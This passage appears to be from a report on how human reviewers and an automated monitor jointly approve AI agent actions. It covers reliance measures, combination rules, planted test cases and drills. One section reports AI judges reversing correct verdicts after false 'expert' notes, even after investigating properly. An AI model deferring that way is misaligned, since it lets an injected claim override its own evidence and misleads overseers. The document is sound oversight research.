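Hiding some verdicts may change how people treat the ones they still see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on abstention, where an AI declines to give advice on some cases. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, answering first and then seeing the AI's advice.

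One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then showed them "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
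| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed reliably between people who believed they were expert and everyone else, but the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people believed they were, not on how often their first answers were right.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted advice 60.6% of the time before the first abstention and 67.2% afterwards. Over the same period, acceptance among the self-rated experts who always received advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Those who experienced abstention also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

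All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not do harm. If the verdicts a monitor still shows include mistakes, the same willingness to listen could lead experienced reviewers to accept more of those mistakes. A company that starts hiding uncertain verdicts should therefore check whether its reviewers become less critical of the confident ones. Reviewers may also learn that a missing verdict means the monitor was unsure, which could make them more careful.

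### Three ways to join two judgments

The company needs a rule for when the monitor and the reviewer disagree about an action. It can block the action if either objects, send the disagreement to a second person, or let the reviewer make the final decision after seeing the monitor's verdict.

Economists have studied rules for combining judgments at least since 1986, when Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations in which everyone must approve a proposal with those in which one approval is enough. Requiring everyone's approval stops more bad proposals but also more good ones. Blocking an action if either the monitor or the reviewer objects likewise stops more bad actions but also more good ones.

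Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right on 70% of cases, the AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right on 80.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It needs the second person on only 40% of cases.

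On six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake detection, the procedure beat a majority vote of three people by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people and makes different mistakes. If their decisions are highly correlated, the procedure cannot beat both the AI alone and the majority vote.

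These results concern overall accuracy, and a company reviewing agent actions may care more about missed harms. Suppose policy sends 10,100 outgoing files to reviewers, and 100 of them are harmful. All of the following numbers are invented:

- The monitor flags 85 of the harmful files and 2% of the harmless ones.
- An unaided reviewer rejects 51 of those 85 harmful files, 40% of the 15 that the monitor misses, and 5% of harmless files.
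- A "safe" label halves the reviewer's rejections, both of harmful files and of harmless ones.
- A reviewer who can override "block" labels follows 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.
- A second person rejects 80% of the harmful files they see and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful files stopped | Harmless files rejected | Second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 85 | 200 | 0 |
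| Reviewer alone, no verdict | 57 | 500 | 0 |
| Block if either objects, verdict hidden | 91 | 690 | 0 |
| Block if either objects, "safe" labels shown | 88 | 445 | 0 |
| Reviewer decides with the verdict in view | 71 | 345 | 0 |
| Second person decides every disagreement | 83 | 78 | 720 |
| Monitor's blocks stand; second person checks the reviewer's other rejections | 90 | 249 | 496 |

If either the monitor or the reviewer can block a file and the reviewer doesn't see the monitor's verdict, the monitor catches 85 files and the reviewer catches six more, for a total of 91. When the reviewer sees the verdict, wrong "safe" labels reduce those six catches to three, and the total falls to 88. The loss is limited because the reviewer cannot release a file the monitor has blocked.

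The reviewer's six catches come with 490 more needless rejections, about 82 for each harmful file caught. This is worthwhile only if sending a harmful file does more damage than 82 needless rejections. The "safe" labels remove three catches and 245 needless rejections, which is the same ratio. In this example they make the reviewer less strict, but no worse at telling harmful files from harmless ones. If the labels had removed three catches but few needless rejections, they would have made the review worse.

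A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict before deciding does better on both measures than one working alone, but stops 14 fewer harmful files than the monitor would alone. Sending every disagreement to a second person nearly eliminates needless rejections, but the two people can then outvote the monitor when it is right.

The last rule avoids most of these problems. The monitor's blocks are final, and the second person sees only files that the reviewer rejected and the monitor did not flag. Compared with the monitor alone, this rule stops about five more harmful files but causes 49 more needless rejections, or roughly ten for each additional harmful file stopped. Its main drawback is that it requires 496 second reviews.

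The ranking depends on the invented numbers, especially the 40%. If reviewers caught only about 5% of what the monitor missed, as Anthropic's testers did, they would add less than one harmful file to the 85 under any of these rules. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the monitor could catch just as little of what it missed.

If the monitor's blocks are final and blocked files never reach reviewers, reviewers can infer that every file they receive was not flagged. To hide the verdict, the company would have to send them the 285 flagged files as well, even though their answers on those files would not change the outcome.

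### What an override costs the reviewer

A rule that gives the reviewer the last word works only if the reviewer feels free to disagree. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on how potential jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI. Michael Bernstein, who also led the earlier experiment with false "Normal" labels, gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

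| What participants read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The public judged a radiologist's mistake more harshly when an AI had been right, even though the mistake was the same. A radiologist who followed a mistaken "normal" result was blamed no more than one who had no AI. Anyone who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to agree with the software, whether or not it reports a problem.

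Reading a case before seeing the AI's result can help protect a reviewer who disagrees with it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist disagreed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Neither version tested a case the AI had missed.

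In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI. He says this is likely to cause patients unnecessary tests and anxiety.

People don't always consider it less reasonable to reject an AI's advice than to accept it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all groups considered rejecting the advice less reasonable than accepting it. American participants rated rejecting it 4.7 out of seven on average and accepting it 5.5. When the AI recommended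 an unusual dose, participants considered the two choices about equally reasonable.

This suggests that a clear standard could protect reviewers who override a verdict. If company policy requires reviewers to open every attachment, one who did so before disagreeing with the monitor can point to the policy. The surveys were online and used invented cases, and most reviewers of agent actions answer to a manager, not a jury. But a manager who asks for an explanation only when a reviewer disagrees with the monitor creates the same incentive to agree. Asking about a random sample of decisions, including agreements, would spread the burden of explaining more fairly.

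### A second AI judge can be biased too

A company might save money by sending disagreements to another AI model instead of a second person. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge may also defer to an earlier verdict. The study tested four models that could run code, query databases and open files to judge whether agents had completed their tasks.

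The researchers first recorded each model's verdict, then repeated the test with a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The false note reversed up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent's work anyway because of the note.

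Access to the evidence was not enough to prevent this. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the model had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Both models were more likely to defer in the runs where they investigated longest. Notes attributed to another AI judge had less influence than those attributed to an expert, but their effect was still substantial.

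On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure misled the models more than false claims of success did. A second AI judge might therefore be more likely to repeat a monitor's false alarms than its misses, though the researchers tested judgments of task success, not of harm.

Telling Sonnet to ignore earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also made correct reviews less useful: they fixed 12% of Sonnet's own mistakes, down from 30%. A company can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the second judge the full record without the first verdict. If the monitor has found something specific, it can pass that on as a question, such as whether the spreadsheet contains salaries. In the experiment, asking Sonnet to check for a problem influenced it far less than telling it the problem was there.

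## Testing whether reviewers still judge for themselves

After a company decides what its reviewers see and whose decision counts, it still has to find out whether the reviewers judge the action themselves or copy the monitor. It can't tell this from how often the reviewer and the monitor agree, although that is the easiest figure to collect.

### What agreement leaves out

Suppose a reviewer and a monitor each reject ten of the same 100 requests. They agree on 90 requests, of which both pass 85 and both reject five. If each had chosen ten rejections at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses these figures to illustrate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

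kappa = (observed − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Two judges who pass everything agree 100% of the time, and kappa is then undefined because chance alone would produce the same result.

A reviewer who copies every verdict shown on an approval screen usually gets a perfect kappa of 1, so agreement is informative only when the reviewer has not seen the verdict. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two people labelled 100 AI-generated workflows as valid or invalid without seeing an AI judge's verdicts, half of which were passes and half fails. They agreed with the judge on 91% of the workflows, a kappa of 0.82. If they had seen the verdicts, copying could have produced the same figures.

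Blind and open review can give very different results. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people reviewing AI-made video advertisements with help from AI judges. Reviewers accepted 75% of one judge's findings that the product looked wrong, but only 46% of its findings were correct according to blind labels. The findings probably swayed the reviewers, though some may have drawn attention to real defects that the blind labellers missed.

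Asking reviewers how much they trust the monitor can't replace testing whether they still judge for themselves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A reviewer could distrust the monitor and still copy its verdict at the end of a long day.

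### Two reliance ratios and a catch rate

Better measures require cases whose right answer the company knows. Suppose a reviewer decides on 200 such requests, sees the monitor's verdict on each and then decides again. These numbers are invented:

| First decision | Monitor's verdict | Requests | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 |
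| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 82.5%, but only because it rises from 75% to 94% in cases where the automated verdict is right. In cases where the verdict is wrong, accuracy falls from 62.5% to 37.5%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios for data of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 30/40, or 75%.
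- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 15/25, or 60%.

The remaining 40% is the rate of switching from a right first answer to a wrong one. A company needs both ratios, because someone who copies every verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It is 40/65 here, or 62%, but it combines good and bad switches, so it would be the same if 20 of the 40 switches had been mistakes instead of 10.

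Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment where 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right on half of the reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could be due to chance. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without making people noticeably better or worse at resisting the AI's mistakes.

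A total score can hide how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's overall reliance on AI advice by two to four percentage points. But they did not reliably change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them.

The two ratios leave out every case in which the reviewer and the monitor agree at first. This matters for safety because those cases include harmful actions that both miss. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, and the ratios leave out four of them. The ratios also combine missed harms with false alarms.

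Suppose ten of the 25 requests in the third row were harmful actions that the monitor had called safe, and the other 15 were false alarms. The reviewer might keep their initial judgment on three of the harmful actions and 12 of the false alarms. Relative self-reliance would still be 60% overall, but only 30% for the harmful actions. If six of the requests in the last row were also harmful, the monitor would have missed 16 harmful actions in total. The reviewer would have caught ten of them before seeing the verdict and three afterwards, so the catch rate on the monitor's misses would have fallen from 63% to 19%.

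This catch rate is the most important number for approvals. It can also be measured when the screen shows the verdict immediately, as long as other reviewers judge the same actions without seeing it.

### The nearest thing to a direct experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers of agent actions to see or not see a monitor's verdict. In the closest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent's behaviour was suspicious, while others tested facts or reasoning.

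One group answered without help. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. These appeared in random order, without showing which was the model's top choice. For a third group, Gemini divided the question into smaller steps and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer from three people in each group.

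| Accuracy | No help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled steps (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Unsafe robot tasks described in detail | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Help hardly changed overall accuracy, but people corrected about 44% fewer of the AI's errors with candidate answers and 40% fewer with pre-filled steps. On the unsafe robot tasks, which most resemble approvals, the share that people would have let through rose from about 10% to 19% with candidate answers and 15% with pre-filled steps. Accuracy on safe robot tasks rose, so people may simply have become more permissive.

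The result was different for 106 questions about agents that might be secretly sabotaging their task. Accuracy on these was about 61% without help, 66% with candidate answers and 72% with pre-filled steps, although the margins of error overlap. AI help may therefore improve people's judgment when they must search a long record for something wrong.

In one large subset of the robot tasks, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they would have accepted. But Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that its monitor missed. Household dangers are probably easier for most people to recognise than dangerous commands, so reviewers may have more independent judgment to lose when they understand what the agent is about to do.

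This study can't establish that the help caused the losses. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study, with different people and no confirmed random assignment, and they describe the comparisons as observational. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help. The "wrong" answers in the table are the ones the models gave when working alone, which may differ from the help people saw.

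The team also found two faults in its data that any similar experiment should check for. On one question set, older answers had given the unaided group about seven votes per question, compared with about three in the other groups, which made its majority vote look better. On another set, the software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format, but almost none from the group with pre-filled steps. The researchers corrected both faults before reporting these results.

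### An experiment on approval screens

A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to one of four screens:

- the request and its files, with no verdict
- the same request with a label, such as "likely safe" or "block"
- the same request with the facts the monitor found, but no conclusion
- the same request with a label that appears only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

All reviewers would be able to open the same files. A fixed policy would decide which actions to escalate, so reviewers couldn't infer anything about the verdict from receiving a request. For each harmful action, some reviewers would see a correct verdict and others a wrong one, so differences in difficulty between actions couldn't explain the results. At least some of the wrong verdicts should be a real monitor's misses, because planted errors may be easier to notice. The evidence-only screen needs some misses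 where the monitor lists the salary sheet but draws the wrong conclusion, and others where it never opened the file.

The main measure would be the catch rate on harmful actions that the monitor had called safe. Reviewers who see no verdict would provide the unaided rate for the same actions. The group that sees the verdict after making a first decision would provide both reliance ratios. It would also show whether reviewers are less careful when they know a verdict is coming, which the German screening study left open. If they are, this group's first decisions would be worse than those of the group with no verdict.

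The software should also record needless rejections, decision times and which files each reviewer opened, to help show whether a reviewer overlooked the salaries or found them and deferred to the label.

### How large it would have to be

In Nottingham, the median reader's catch rate on the software's misses fell from 71% to 39%. An experiment should be able to detect a fall half that size, from 71% to 55%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

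*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 140 harmful cases per condition. If one escalation in 100 contains a planted harmful case, each condition needs 14,000 escalations.

Other assumptions change the size considerably:

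| Assumption | Harmful cases per condition | Escalations per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls from 71% to 55% | 140 | 14,000 |
| Catch rate falls from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham | 35 | 3,500 |
| Catch rate falls from 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 90,000 |
| 71% to 55%, with a stricter threshold because three screens are compared with no verdict | 185 | 18,500 |
| 71% to 55%, with five harmful cases per reviewer | 250 | 25,000 |

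The third row starts from roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught what the monitor missed. When reviewers catch so little, a verdict can do little harm, and measuring that harm takes a lot of testing.

The last row adjusts for the fact that one person's five decisions are not independent observations. With *m* cases per person, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With five cases and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Using the same harmful action many times causes a similar problem, so the experiment also needs a wide range of actions.

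All these figures assume that the monitor misses every harmful case, which would make it useless. If the monitor were as sensitive as Anthropic's (83%), the experiment would need about 820 harmful cases for it to miss 140, and so 82,000 escalations per condition. A monitor that caught half of the harmful cases would be a compromise. It would reduce the number of escalations to 28,000 per condition, but its labels would be less reliable than a good monitor's.

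The basic version is feasible. In each condition, 140 people could each review 100 requests, only one of them harmful. At 30 seconds per request, a session would last 50 minutes. This would show some of the decline in attention over a session, but not habits that develop over months.

Raising the share of problem cases, as Yan and the consent ledger's designers did, would take much less work. But people search harder when problems are common, so catch rates from such experiments may be misleading. Researchers could sensibly compare all four screens at a high rate of harm, then test the most promising one against no verdict at a realistic rate.

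### Planting known cases in live work

A company can collect similar data during normal work by planting harmful requests, because ordinary decisions include too few of them to measure reviewers' catch rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

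Airport security uses this method in baggage screening. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. On an approval screen, the software could insert a request to send a spreadsheet with a hidden salary sheet outside the company, and send nothing even if the reviewer approves.

Planted cases alone measure how much reviewers catch. To learn whether the monitor's verdict affects this, the company could hide it on a random half of both planted and ordinary requests. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 200 escalations a week and one in 100 is planted, so that together they see 20 planted cases a week. If the monitor labeled all of these safe, 14 weeks would provide 140 planted cases with the verdict shown and 140 with it hidden. These counts don't adjust for each reviewer judging many of the cases.

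The software should mix hidden and visible verdicts instead of switching from one to the other after several weeks. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, one reviewer worked through 60 advertisements with the AI judges' findings hidden. The share of scenes in which the reviewer marked the product as wrong fell from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. One person's results don't establish a general pattern, but they show that review can change over time even when verdicts are hidden.

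Individual scores would be very imprecise. A reviewer who sees two planted cases a week would see 40 in 20 weeks. If they caught 28, or 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The results are better for comparing screens across a team than for ranking individual reviewers.

### Do planted cases keep people alert?

Planted cases might improve detection by making harmful requests more common or by giving reviewers feedback, but the evidence for either effect on approvals is indirect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted mammography cases in a working clinic, and radiologists still missed 30% of the added cancers when about 1% of women had cancer. A rate of one in 100 is therefore probably too low to produce the alertness seen in a laboratory.

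Feedback may help more, but perhaps only briefly. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to lose their extra alertness after a single task without a defect. If reviewers behave similarly, one test per 100 requests would keep them alert for only a few of the others. There is a much stronger case for planting requests to measure detection than to maintain it.

Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted requests, which might name a project nobody recognises or use a file that has appeared before. The measured catch rate would then rise without reviewers catching any more real harm. To check for this, the company could plant harmless requests that look the same but have no hidden sheet. If reviewers often reject those too, they are probably recognising the test rather than finding the danger.

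Tests also take time from real requests, and a reviewer may ask colleagues about a suspicious file that doesn't exist. The software should therefore reveal each test as soon as the reviewer decides, and the company should stop testing during emergencies.

### Drills with deliberately wrong verdicts

In a planted case, the monitor can give whatever verdict it reaches. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the AI's output wrong on purpose to see whether people follow it. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

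In their main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send it, the software would block the email and tell the doctor about the mistake. Doctors who kept missing errors could take a training course. A similar drill for approvals would attach a false "likely safe" label to a planted harmful request.

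A failed drill doesn't prove that the reviewer relies too much on the label, because they might have approved the planted spreadsheet without it. The company also has to show the same request without the label to other reviewers and compare how often each group catches the problem.

Drills also make the monitor look less reliable than it is. If one escalation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor labels 17% of those "likely safe", it makes fewer than two such mistakes in 10,000 escalations. One drill per 1,000 escalations would add ten more false labels, so the company would have planted about six in every seven. Reviewers might then come to distrust a monitor that rarely makes this mistake.

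Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may over-correct and start rejecting good advice. They also warn that drills could make employees anxious or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools. To limit these harms, they recommend explaining each drill afterwards and letting staff suspend drills when a delay would be dangerous. Where even a brief error could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

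No evidence yet shows that the drills work. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students, divided into groups with no AI, with AI, and with AI plus one or two drills, but report no results. A trial on approvals should measure both reliance ratios before and after the drills. If relative self-reliance rose while relative AI reliance fell by a similar amount, reviewers would be more stubborn but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

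Scores should also count mistakes on harmless requests, so that nobody can pass every drill by rejecting everything.
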